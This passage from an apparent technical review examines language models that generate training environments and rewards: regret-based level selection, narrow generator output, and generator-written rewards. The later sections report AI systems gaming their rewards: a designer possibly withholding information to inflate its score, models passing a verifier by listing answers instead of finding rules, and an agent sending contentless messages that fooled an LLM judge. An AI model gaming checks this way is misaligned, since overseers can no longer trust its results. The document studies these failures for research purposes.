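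PACE outperformed PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization on 12 hand-designed mazes. The average over the middle half of its results was 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the next best method. Its lead on Craftax was smaller, at 0.694 against 0.618, and the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The experiments did not include PAIRED.

The score has a weakness of its own, because luck also moves the weights. In the two-door maze there is nothing to learn, so the true gradient is zero. But any batch of attempts contains lucky and unlucky choices, and these affect the trial update. Because the score squares the change, these random movements never cancel out, and the maze keeps a positive score. In the crumb maze, every attempt ends with the 0.3 that the mouse expects, so the weights barely move and PACE drops the level. That is reasonable for choosing levels the student can learn from now, but it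 doesn't protect against the regret that remains.

### SPADE and the value of a hint

A student that understands language can try a level again with advice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use this to estimate regret in programs that nobody has solved. SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments) trains one language model in two roles. As the designer, the model writes an environment in Python and then a hint of a few sentences. As the agent, it plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The estimated regret is

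average reward with the hint − average reward without it

In one game, the hint nearly revealed the pattern of moves to use, and the average reward rose from 0 to 1. In another, the hint narrowed the range of settings to search, and the average reward rose from 0.30 to 0.65. The regret estimate is close to zero if the agent has already mastered a game or can't win even with the hint.

To get new ideas, the designer reads a document from a collection of 15,000 before writing each environment. It also receives examples of earlier environments with high estimated regret. In the games setting, the documents cover mathematics and science. Each training round uses 24 games that exercise skills such as spatial reasoning and logical deduction, and the designer replaces the games every four rounds. In the tool-use setting, the documents contain code, and each program simulates a set of tools and the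 records they change. The agent receives three to five user instructions one at a time and earns a reward only if it completes all of them. The hint outlines the steps, but the agent still has to find details such as record numbers.

Between replacements, the agent plays each game 64 times without the hint, so the 16 attempts with the hint add 25% more plays. Both roles share the same weights, and training updates them for both.

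Liu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models for 400 rounds in the games setting and tested them on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning puzzles. They compared SPADE with training on a fixed set of games that the same model had written in advance, and with training on *RLVE*'s hand-written environments.

| Average benchmark score | Before training | Fixed set of games | *RLVE* | SPADE |
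|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion parameters | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

Most of the largest model's gain came from the reasoning puzzles, while its scores on the two mathematics competitions rose by only about one point. In the tool-use setting, its scores rose from 49.0 to 54.7 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent. The designer's prompt targeted the same general type of task as these benchmarks, although the designer never saw their data.

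### How much of the gain comes from regret?

The reward that trained the designer was only partly regret:

0.4 × scaled regret + 0.6 × difficulty score

The difficulty score is highest when the agent wins 40% to 60% of its games without the hint and falls steadily outside that range, so it resembles learnability more than regret.

If the agent wins half its attempts at a game with or without the hint, the designer earns 0.6 even though the estimated regret is zero. Suppose another game is impossible for the agent without the hint and easy with it, so the scaled regret is 1. If the difficulty score is zero for a game the agent never wins unaided, the designer earns only 0.4. Minimax regret would rank the second game higher, but SPADE ranks the first higher unless the second game's difficulty score is above a third of its maximum. Preferring the first game has the same practical justification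 as learnability.

Liu and colleagues tested the designer's reward by replacing the whole blend with "learning potential", the distance between the agent's success in a game and its recent average for that skill. This alternative can give the same score to a game the agent always wins and a game it never wins. They also changed other parts of the system:

| Version of the 30-billion-parameter run | Average benchmark score |
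|---|---|
| Complete SPADE | 58.3 |
| Learning potential as the designer's reward | 55.9 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| Fixed set of games written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Before training | 50.2 |
| No designer training and no memory | 40.5 |

The blended reward beat learning potential by 2.4 points, but learning potential still achieved about 70% of the gain. No version kept the difficulty score and removed regret, so the experiment can't show how much the hints contributed. Each trained version's score also comes from the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks, which tends to inflate all the scores.

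The two smaller models give another reason for caution. Their estimated regret was negative for long stretches of training, so the hints made the agent's results worse on average. SPADE treats a negative estimate as zero, so the difficulty score probably supplied most of the designer's reward during those periods. Both models still gained more than five points.

Sampling noise can also make a useless hint look useful. If the agent wins half its attempts at a game with or without the hint, two sets of 16 attempts will often differ by chance. If negative differences are replaced with zero, the estimate averages about 0.07. Among 24 such games, the highest estimate would average about 0.34, and the designer's memory favours games with high estimates.

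### What the hint misses

Liu and colleagues write that their reward implements PAIRED's minimax regret objective, with the hinted agent in place of the antagonist. One clear advantage over PAIRED is that the designer has access to the program, so it can write "find the key and use it at the door" even if the agent has never used a key. PAIRED's antagonist would have to discover this by trial and error.

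Whether the hint measures regret depends on how well the agent plays with it:

true regret = (best return − return with hint) + (return with hint − return without hint)

SPADE measures only the last bracket. The paper's proof assumes that the other bracket is zero, meaning that every hint lets every policy achieve the best possible return. It also assumes that the agent could learn to play just as well without hints. Then, if a hint still helped in some environment, the designer could get a higher reward by writing only that environment. So at an equilibrium, no hint helps, and the agent plays optimally in every environment.

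If hints are imperfect but the hinted agent always comes within s of the best return, the same argument shows only that the agent's regret at equilibrium is at most s. In the crumb maze, s is still 0.7 with a hint about reaching the crumb quickly.

A shortfall like this can arise because the designer misunderstands its own program or misses a better solution than the one it found. It can also arise when the hint is excellent but the agent lacks the skill to follow it. For example, the agent may use the right method for a long calculation and still make a mistake every time. SPADE then gives the same estimate as it would for an impossible game. Since the designer and the agent use the same weights, a misunderstanding in one is likely to appear in the other, much as PAIRED's two agents both lacked the key skill.

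The designer can also widen the gap, and so raise its reward, by leaving necessary information out of the game and putting it in the hint. Hints include the expected answer format, so a game that doesn't specify its format could show high regret even if the agent already has the right answer. Liu and colleagues found that the share of physics games that displayed the governing formula at the start fell from 25% to 5% during training. They interpret this as the designer learning to make harder games, but the drop would also be expected if the designer were learning to withhold information that the hint can supply. The proof excludes this behavior by treating each hint as fixed. In PAIRED, too, the adversary that sets the task and the antagonist that produces the better result can both act to widen the gap.

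The instructions to the designer forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, which limits the most obvious abuse. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not proved the method produces an optimal curriculum.

Some games allow a direct check, because the designer's prompts ask for a "solution" function in every program. If that function outputs moves the game can execute, and the game has no randomness, the return from playing them is a lower bound on the best achievable return that doesn't depend on the agent's skill. If the solution earns 1.0 and the hinted agent earns 0.3, the hinted agent is at least 0.7 short of the best achievable return. For some games, however, the prompts accept a description of the goal instead of moves, which means there is nothing to run.

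## What the generator's own distribution leaves out

Even a perfect regret estimate can only rank levels that the generator has already written. The designer of a template decides how often each feature appears, but when a language model writes the levels, this depends on the generator distribution P(θ | c), which acts as an unstated prior over training levels. If the model almost always puts two features together, a student can learn to pursue the wrong one, and a better rule for choosing levels may not help.

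### The cheese behind the last door

Suppose a research group asks a language model for 500 mazes with several doors and cheese behind one of them. The mouse can see the whole maze. In stories and games the prize tends to come at the end, so the model puts the cheese behind the last door in 999 programs out of every 1,000. A mouse that has learned "go to the last door" then does as well as one that has learned "go to the cheese" in almost every maze. The share of distinguishing levels, α, is 0.001, small enough for the expected-value theorem to let the proxy goal survive slightly imperfect training. If the model writes the programs independently, the chance that none of the 500 is distinguishing is

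(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

In about 61% of cases, then, no maze in the training set distinguishes the two goals. PLR can replay one rare maze for thousands of training episodes, but it can't replay a maze the generator never wrote. In the other 39% of cases, the set usually contains one or two distinguishing mazes. That share is well below the 1% to 10% that domain randomization needed in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese mazes, so selecting by regret could make a large difference.

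A template can make up for a small α by generating many levels, because each additional maze takes almost no compute. Writing a program with a language model takes more compute, so training sets contain far fewer of these programs. The table gives the chance of drawing no distinguishing level.

| Levels drawn independently | α = 0.001 | α = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 programs | 61% | 99.5% |
| 1,827 programs, as in *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 16% | 98% |
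| 3,000 programs | 5% | 97% |
| 1.6 million mazes from a template | About 0 | About 0 |

At *Agent World Model*'s price of $57 per 100 environments, 3,000 programs would cost about $1,700. Reaching the same 5% with α = 0.00001 would take about 300,000 programs and cost about $170,000. Running each program more often doesn't help much, because a line of code that assigns the cheese to the last door does so in every episode, even in the many programs that draw a new layout each time.

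The real chance of missing the level is probably higher, because programs from one model aren't independent. Suppose that the model's habit depends on the prompt. With 99 prompts out of 100, it always puts the cheese behind the last door. With the remaining prompt, it puts the cheese elsewhere in one program out of ten. The average α is still 0.001, but if the group picks one prompt at random and uses it for all 500 programs, the chance of no distinguishing level is 99%. More generally, (1 − α)ⁿ is a convex function of α, so by Jensen's inequality

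average of (1 − α)ⁿ ≥ (1 − average α)ⁿ

A tendency that all the programs share can therefore raise the chance of missing the level, but never lower it. Picking a new prompt at random for each program would bring the chance back to 61%.

### Where the habits come from

Training on a large collection of text and code teaches a language model which things tend to occur together. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that generative models then exaggerate the most common patterns. In one experiment, Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship. Even when a story began with a nurse and "his partner", the model sometimes twisted the plot to make the nurse a woman. The prompt didn't ask for a link between nurses and women, and a maze generator could link cheese with last doors in the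 same way.

Developers then train the model to be a useful assistant, which usually narrows its output further. The prompt also affects the output. DiCode, for instance, includes example programs that resemble the parent level. If the cheese is behind the last door in all the examples, it will probably be there in the new level too.

Sampling settings can make a rare choice impossible. Suppose that when placing the cheese, the model gives the last door a probability of 99% and another door 1%. A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. At T = 0.6, which Liu and colleagues used for SPADE's designer, the 1% falls to about 0.05%. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely options whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If that total is 95%, the last door reaches it alone, so the model never writes the other door and α is exactly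 zero.

The validity filter then lowers α if unusual programs fail it more often than ordinary ones. If 90% of ordinary mazes pass but only 45% of distinguishing ones do, α falls from 0.001 to about 0.0005, and the chance of finding no distinguishing maze among 500 accepted programs rises to 78%. In *AutoEnv* (2025), only 60% of environments based on purely model-written themes passed every validation stage. Human review of the themes raised this to 80%, mainly by reducing inconsistent rules.

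Feedback from the student can break a generator's habit if it points to a distinguishing level, but it can also narrow what the generator produces. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a model for proposing tasks that affect the student in the same way as reference tasks. In Lean, a formal language for mathematical proofs, the references were proofs that also appeared in the model's prompt, so the model could earn reward by copying them. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), one model proposes programs and another predicts their output. Habits from pretraining are not the only danger there, because training could collapse even in a tiny artificial language designed to rule out any influence from familiar syntax.

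### How much post-training narrows a model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks, converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the distances between answers. The Think versions had learned from reasoning traces by two other models, while the Instruct versions had learned from a broader mix of sources.

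| Change in diversity, as a share of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Learning from preferences between answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity remaining | 38% | 34% |

Versions trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of the base model's diversity. But they solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

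Varied wording can hide a loss of diversity in meaning. In story writing, Think's score for lexical variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Similarly, a collection of mazes could have many different names and settings but all share the same solution.

Some of the loss of diversity is harmless, because training removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. A request for an interesting maze is probably more like a request for a story than like the programming test, which asks for functions with one specified behaviour. Training reduced the effective number of different stories among 16 from 6.9 to about 2.6, even though a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories more than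 97% of the time.

One proposed cause is typicality bias. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to give familiar answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that attributes most of the loss of diversity to preference training. After this training, 40% to 79% of questions in one benchmark produced answers that all meant the same thing. The Olmo results suggest that the cause depends on the data, since Think had lost most of its diversity before preference training began. The same paper reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Tracing a maze generator's tendencies would likewise require access to its training data, which many developers don't publish.

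### Do different models share the same habits?

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models converge on similar answers. In its best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time and reported two main clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and reanalysed 2,150 of the original project's responses. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new responses and 90.2% of the original ones, while weavers appeared in only 13.6% and 3.3%. The models had one dominant answer and a long tail of rarer ones. A similar distribution would be better for a maze generator than one with only two answers, because the generator could still produce unusual levels.

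They also criticized the original similarity measure, which compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs with different ideas exceeded the original similarity threshold 20% to 32% of the time. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested. The comparison also lacked a human baseline, which matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

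### Diversity in generated environments

Liu and colleagues measured the diversity of SPADE's generated programs with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains. The score was 0.68 per program with outside documents in the designer's prompt and 0.04 without them, when the designer at one point wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row. At those rates, 500 programs would count as about 340 different ones with the documents and 20 without. If these were independent draws with α = 0.001, the chance of no distinguishing level would be 71% with the documents and 98% without. The conversion is rough because the score compares whole programs, not the placement of the cheese.

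*GameSmith* (2026) reports a Vendi score of 9.1 for the mechanics of its generated games, compared with 2.5 for three hand-made games. But a set of three games can't score above 3, so a larger set can easily beat it. Variety does seem to help student models learn. In *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025), removing a reward for varied questions reduced a small model's mathematics scores by about 4 points on average.

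However, the usual measures can miss the relevant kind of variety. Li and colleagues list methods such as removing similar tasks, clustering game ideas and tracking combinations of tools. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) argues that most existing measures look at surface features, which may not reflect what a student learns. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that measures can mislead when tasks vary within each round of training but repeat across rounds, or when tasks with different wording require the same reasoning.

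*LogicEnvGen* (2026) uses a measure closer to what is needed to separate goals. It lists the variables that control how a task unfolds and calculates the share of their possible values that appear in at least one environment. But even full coverage can leave two features perfectly correlated. Suppose the cheese and the last door can each be on the left or the right. One maze with both on the left and another with both on the right cover every value, yet never separate the cheese from the last door. Counting pairs of values would reveal the problem, because only two of the four possible pairs appear.

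None of these studies tests whether patterns in a generator's output cause goal misgeneralization. Separate experiments provide evidence that generators produce a narrow range of levels and that proxy goals can persist when levels that distinguish them from the intended goal are rare. A direct test could measure which features always occur together in a generated set, train a student on that set, and then test the student on levels where those features appear separately.

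### Adding the missing levels

Some remedies make new kinds of levels likely enough to appear in training, while others only change the weights of levels that already exist.

| Remedy | Can it supply the missing maze? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Replay by regret or learnability | No | Needs an example first |
| Higher temperature | Yes, by making rare choices likelier | Broken code |
| List of options with probabilities | Yes, if the maze is on the list | The model's own ideas |
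| Outside documents | Sometimes | Documents may share the habit |
| Archive with a novelty test | Sometimes | The test must detect the relevant feature |
| Several generators | Yes, if their habits differ | Shared habits |
| Edits that separate features | Yes | The edit must change the relevant feature |
| Request for counterexamples | Yes | Someone must name the proxy |

Raising the temperature to 1.5 would increase the probability of the 1% choice in the earlier example to about 4.5%, but it would also make mistakes more likely. Suppose a program has 2,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model writes one at a time), and each token has a 0.1% chance of breaking the code at a temperature of 1. About 14% of programs would work. At 1.5, the chance of an error per token would rise to about 1%, and only about two programs in a billion would work. A pipeline that writes a description before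 the code could raise the temperature for the description alone.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another method, Verbalized Sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks from the list. A maze designer could ask for ten places to hide the cheese and draw one. This may work because models often describe a distribution better than they sample from it. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models came closer to the distribution of human answers when asked to state it directly than when prompted repeatedly for individual answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the difference to post-training.

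Rewording the prompt can also help, though perhaps less than it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that requests for original metaphors made answers much more varied by several measures. With the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

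Outside documents gave SPADE much of its variety. Liu and colleagues also cite Ivison (2026), who found that generators learned to exploit explicit diversity rewards, while outside documents stayed effective the longest. Still, there is no particular reason to expect documents about mathematics or physics to lead a generator to move the cheese away from the last door.

An archive like OMNI-EPIC's can also push the generator towards new ideas. In *CompassPlay*, giving more weight to novel tasks reduced copying, and the system matched a baseline's coverage with 40% fewer GPU-hours. But if a novelty test compares descriptions, a maze set in a hospital may count as new even though its cheese is still behind the last door.

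Using several generators helps only if they tend to write different environments. If one model never writes a distinguishing maze and another does so 1% of the time, taking 250 programs from each reduces the chance of finding none to 8%. If both write one only 0.1% of the time (α = 0.001), the chance is still 61%. Wang and colleagues found that diversity was nearly the same with three different generator models, and attributed this to the design of their pipeline. But models with similar diversity scores may still write different kinds of environments, so this result is little evidence about whether combining them would help.

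Edits can target the problem more directly. ACCEL could move the cheese easily because its position was already a parameter. In a program, an editor has to find the line that places the cheese and change only that. If designers can list the relevant features, they need only a few levels to separate them. Software testers use designs that cover every pair of values in a small number of tests, and for 20 features with two values each, eight levels are enough. The list can't include a feature that nobody has noticed, but searching the generated code for values that always occur together could suggest candidates.

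Asking the generator for counterexamples to a named proxy is probably the easiest remedy. If 50 mazes with the cheese behind an earlier door were added to the original 500, α would rise to about 9%. The mouse would then regularly see evidence that the last door isn't the goal, even if training didn't select mazes by regret.

The model might not follow the request reliably. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three language models to favour one side of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism. The models quickly came to favour that side by default, which the paper calls default collapse. With more training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer matched it. Training them only to recognize the matching answers restored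 much of their ability to follow these instructions. The experiments used deliberately one-sided training on values, so an ordinary model may have no trouble moving the cheese. The risk seems greater for a generator that trains repeatedly on rewards for its own levels, as SPADE's designer does.

Counterexamples can also introduce a new proxy. *AutoEnv* includes environments that reverse the usual meanings of things, which should make them harder, but agents scored higher in them. The researchers think the generator probably made those environments simpler. In Rios-Sialer's nurse experiment, specifying a male nurse also led to more same-sex relationships in the stories. If every maze with the cheese behind an earlier door is small, the mouse could learn to seek the cheese in small mazes and the last door in large ones. Designers therefore need to compare counterexamples with ordinary levels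 on other features too, or make them by minimally editing ordinary levels.

### The case for a human-like prior

A generator without human-like habits might never write a maze. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* argues that agents don't have to explore the vast space of possible worlds alone, because language models make the search manageable by directing it towards useful environments.

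*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) explores a different starting point, similar to Solomonoff's prior, which gives a program of |p| bits a weight of 2^(−|p|). This prior is not biased toward last doors, but it would give a particular 1,000-bit maze program a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The method therefore also trains its generator and makes small changes to programs that earned high rewards. It may suit a student that needs to learn general patterns, but would be a poor way to find mazes with cheese.

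Human-like habits may also match the situations a student will meet. If the cheese is behind the last door 99.9% of the time in use, a mouse that always goes there loses, on average, at most 0.1% of the maximum possible return. The loss comes entirely from the rare exceptions, so whether it is acceptable depends on how much they matter. A habit that does little harm in a maze could be dangerous in a medical assistant.

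Human conventions may also make the intended goal easier to learn. A language model usually gives objects meaningful names and makes keys open doors. A student that reads "find the cheese" also has evidence about its goal that the reward doesn't provide. These cues could favour the intended goal even when α is zero. But a student that learned from text similar to the language model's may also expect prizes behind the last door, and so adopt the proxy more readily.

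The argument for human-like habits is also weaker for a model whose output is less varied than the human writing it learned from. Olmo's base model, which learned mainly to continue existing text, produced much more varied stories than its post-trained versions did. But post-trained models are usually better at writing working code, so a pipeline could take ideas from human documents or a base model and have a post-trained model turn them into programs. SPADE uses its documents in roughly this way.

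## When the generator also writes the reward

A generator that puts the cheese behind the last door 999 times out of 1,000 at least pays the mouse for eating cheese. In many generated environments, though, the same model also writes the code that decides what to pay for. The reward function then depends on the level, as it does in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*:

R: S × A × Θ → ℝ

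Return and regret in a level now use that level's own reward. Neither definition includes R*, the reward the designers want, so a student can have zero regret in every level and still do nothing the designers wanted.

### Inflated rewards

Suppose the generator writes two mazes and rewards are not discounted. In the gate maze, the cheese is worth 1 and the mouse never reaches it. In the corridor maze, the cheese is worth 1,000 and the mouse reaches it 99.5% of the time. The mouse's regret is 1 in the gate maze and 5 in the corridor maze, so an adversary that maximizes regret picks the corridor maze, even though the mouse has almost mastered it.

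Multiplying a level's reward by a positive number k multiplies every return in the level by k, including the best one, so

regret with reward kR = k × regret with reward R

If PAIRED's adversary could write rewards, it could make regret, which it is trained to maximize, a thousand times larger by multiplying a level's rewards by 1,000. It would then have little incentive to look for harder levels.

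Limiting returns to between 0 and 1 prevents the worst of this, but a maze whose cheese is worth 0.01 can then never have a regret above 0.01, and the adversary will ignore it however badly the mouse does there. Dividing by the range of possible returns removes scale completely:

normalized regret = (best return − student's return) / (best return − worst return)

The gate maze now scores 1 and the corridor maze 0.005. (An impossible maze has the same best and worst return, so its score has to be set to zero by convention.) But the formula requires estimates of both the best and worst possible returns, and it magnifies trivial differences. If the best route through a maze earns 0.501 and the worst earns 0.500, taking the worst route counts as much as missing the cheese.

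Learnability doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated only from the student's success rate. But that rate depends on the code that defines success, which the generator may also have written.

### Levels that look alike and pay for opposite things

A mouse stands between two levers and can see both. Level A gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever, and level B gives a reward of 1 for pulling the right one. If the mouse pulls the left lever with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in level A and p in level B. The two regrets add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more, whatever p is.

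The arithmetic is the same as in the room with 100 levers, but there the mouse lacked a fact about the room. Here it can see everything in the room and lacks only the line of code that says what earns the reward. The same conflict can arise in any maze. Take a level that pays an amount R between 0 and 1 at the end of the episode, and add a copy that pays 1 − R. For every policy,

regret in the original + regret in the copy = best return − worst return

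where both returns on the right are for the original level. No policy can therefore have a worst-case regret below half that range. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' main theorem assumes that the policy observes the level. Once levels can differ in their rewards, the policy has to observe the reward too, or at least some clue that reveals it.

Suppose 90% of the generated levels reward pulling the left lever and the other 10% reward pulling the right. A student that maximizes its average return always pulls left, while one that minimizes worst-case regret pulls each lever half the time, however rare the right-lever levels are. If those 10% are coding mistakes, they don't change what the first student does, but they influence the second as much as all the correct programs combined.

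### Learning the wrong goal well

Even an ordinary program can produce a wrong reward. Suppose a generator adds 0.1 per move for staying alive, in a maze where eating the cheese earns 1 and ends the episode, and the mouse has at most 128 moves. A mouse that eats the cheese on move 14 earns 2.4. The best policy under this reward is to wander until the last move and then eat the cheese, which earns 13.8. The faster mouse therefore has a regret of 11.4, and training to reduce regret will teach it to delay eating the cheese.

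The regret guarantee can tolerate small errors. Suppose that the student sees each level, and that for every policy in every level the written return is within δ of the return under R*. If the student comes within ε of the best written return everywhere, it loses at most

ε + 2δ

of the return the designers care about. The bound contains δ twice because the written reward may overrate the student's policy and underrate the best one. But δ has to cover every policy. If a single exploit earns the full written reward of 1 and is worth nothing to the designers, δ is 1 and the bound is useless.

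Selecting levels by regret can also increase the damage. Suppose 10 mazes out of 1,000 look like the others but contain code that rewards reaching the corner and gives nothing for the cheese. A mouse that has learned to fetch the cheese might have a regret of 0.01 in the 990 correct mazes and 1 in the 10 faulty ones. Prioritized level replay will keep returning to the faulty mazes because their regret is high, which is also why it keeps returning to rare distinguishing levels. As the student gets better at the intended task, more of the levels with the highest regret will be ones with mistakes in them.

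An algorithm that selects by learnability would drop these ten mazes, since the mouse never succeeds in them. It would do worse with a check that is too lenient, because a maze has the highest possible learnability when the mouse passes its check by accident half the time.

### Generated rewards with a fixed measure of success

Language models wrote rewards for existing environments before they wrote many environments. In *Eureka* (2023), GPT-4 wrote reward programs for simulated robots. The system trained a robot with each program and kept the one whose robot did best. It then gave GPT-4 a summary of how training had gone, so that the model could edit particular parts of the reward and try again. The resulting rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in the Isaac collection and on 15 of 20 tasks in the Dexterity collection. Rewards written by the weaker GPT-3.5 still did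 so on most of the Isaac tasks.

Most of *Eureka*'s rewards correlated only weakly with the human rewards they outperformed, so an expert can't judge a generated reward by how closely it resembles the one they would have written. *Eureka* could evaluate its rewards by their results because people had supplied a fixed measure of success for each task.

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) groups *Eureka* with *Text2Reward* (also from 2023) and several later systems that write or refine reward programs. It argues that these systems usually treat quality as a property of the reward alone, when it also depends on how capable the student already is. It treats each generated reward as a hypothesis, tested by copying the partly trained student, training each copy briefly with a different reward, and scoring all the copies on the same measure. The comparisons were unreliable for weak students,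 which hadn't yet reached the situations where the rewards differ.

Their main task, FrankaCabinet, has a robot arm and a sparse reward. Each figure below is an average over eight runs.

| Training schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-faithful reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Short warm-up with a denser reward, then the faithful one | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up twice as long | 0.233 | 0.089 |

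With rewards written by a language model, the short warm-up raised peak success from 0.145 to 0.207 in one set of candidates and from 0.211 to 0.639 in another. The runs varied a lot, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that any one schedule is best. Still, the results give designers a practical reason to train on rewards that don't describe the goal, at least for a while, though this is safe only if they keep track of the goal in some other way.

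### Generated rewards with a generated measure of success

Faldor and colleagues argue that OMNI-EPIC's generated success check is less open to exploitation than its reward function, because the robot doesn't train on it. They also tried using models to judge the robot's behaviour from images, but found them too inaccurate in preliminary tests.

The code printed for the construction-site task shows how closely the reward function and the success check can be connected. The task description asks the robot to pick up each piece of rubble and put it in the right bin. The code counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it, and then as placed when the piece touches the correct bin. The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. The success check reads the list of placed pieces that the reward function filled in, so a mistake in the list affects both. A robot could pass by pushing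 the rubble against the outside of the blocks and driving back to where it started, though no robot ever trained on this task.

In Craftax, a correct reward caused trouble because it was in the wrong proportion. DiCode's levels kept the game's own rewards for things like collecting resources and eating. Without a further incentive, students collected those easy rewards and ignored the goal that the language model had set. That misled the generator as well, since a level that students ignored looked the same as a level that was too hard. DiCode therefore adds a bonus for completing the goal:

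bonus = max(d, 2 × average return in the real game)

Here d is a minimum, and the average comes from the student's previous round of training. If the student averages 40 points in the real game, completing the goal earns it 80. The bonus has to be large because completing the goal ends the level, so the student can't collect any more reward there. DiCode also withholds the game's usual reward for any achievement that the level's starting state already satisfies.

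This deliberate use of scale works because people wrote the formula. The generator can choose which achievements make up the goal, but it can't raise the bonus.

### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

For language-model agents, the reward code is usually a verifier, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites work in which randomly flipping up to 15% of the verdicts did little harm to training, because such errors average out. Errors from a weak test don't average out, since the test accepts the same wrong program every time.

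Zhang measured the effect in a preregistered experiment, fixing the analysis before collecting the data. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a different set of about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang ran this with five random seeds, for 400 training steps per run, then scored both copies on held-out tasks using the larger test sets.

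The copy trained on the weaker tests finished only 0.20 percentage points behind. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable difference. But the weaker tests rewarded a lot of incorrect code. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were wrong. The rest could reflect faults in the extra tests. In two other model families, the share of wrong programs was 45% and 63%.

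The model doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the tests. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs was as high at the start of training as later on, and the untrained models already made the same mistakes that training went on to reward.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found much more active exploitation on a different kind of task. A model sees descriptions of several trains, some going east and some going west, and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". The verifier only checks whether the answer assigns the right direction to each train, so a model can pass by listing each train's direction without finding a rule.

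To detect these shortcuts, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars and check the same answer again, because a real rule still works after the renaming and a list of names doesn't. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Across all models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. Models not trained with verifiable rewards produced none.

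That last comparison is weak evidence about the cause, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues got more convincing evidence from a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of one model with the same procedure but different verifiers. With the ordinary verifier, a gap opened partway through training between the reward the model earned and the reward it would have earned after renaming, and it kept growing. The gap stayed near zero with the renaming verifier.

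One flawed verifier may have done much less damage than the other because their flaws differ, though the models and training runs also differ. Each weak Python test accepts particular wrong answers to one task, and in the largest group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different. Listing the trains works on every task, so each success makes the model more likely to do it on the next one.

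Something similar happened with *Gaia2*, a set of simulated smartphone tasks by Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026). Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution and uses a language model to judge flexible parts, such as the wording of a message. When the researchers used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to send convoluted messages that had no useful content but that the judge accepted. Adding a general style check stopped this in follow-up experiments.

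On 450 hand-labelled attempts, the *Gaia2* verifier had a precision of 0.99, meaning that 99% of the attempts it accepted were correct. A language model judging alone had a precision of 0.53. But the attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, and a student trained against a verifier will search for kinds of answers that such a sample doesn't contain.

### Measuring a verifier's mistakes exactly

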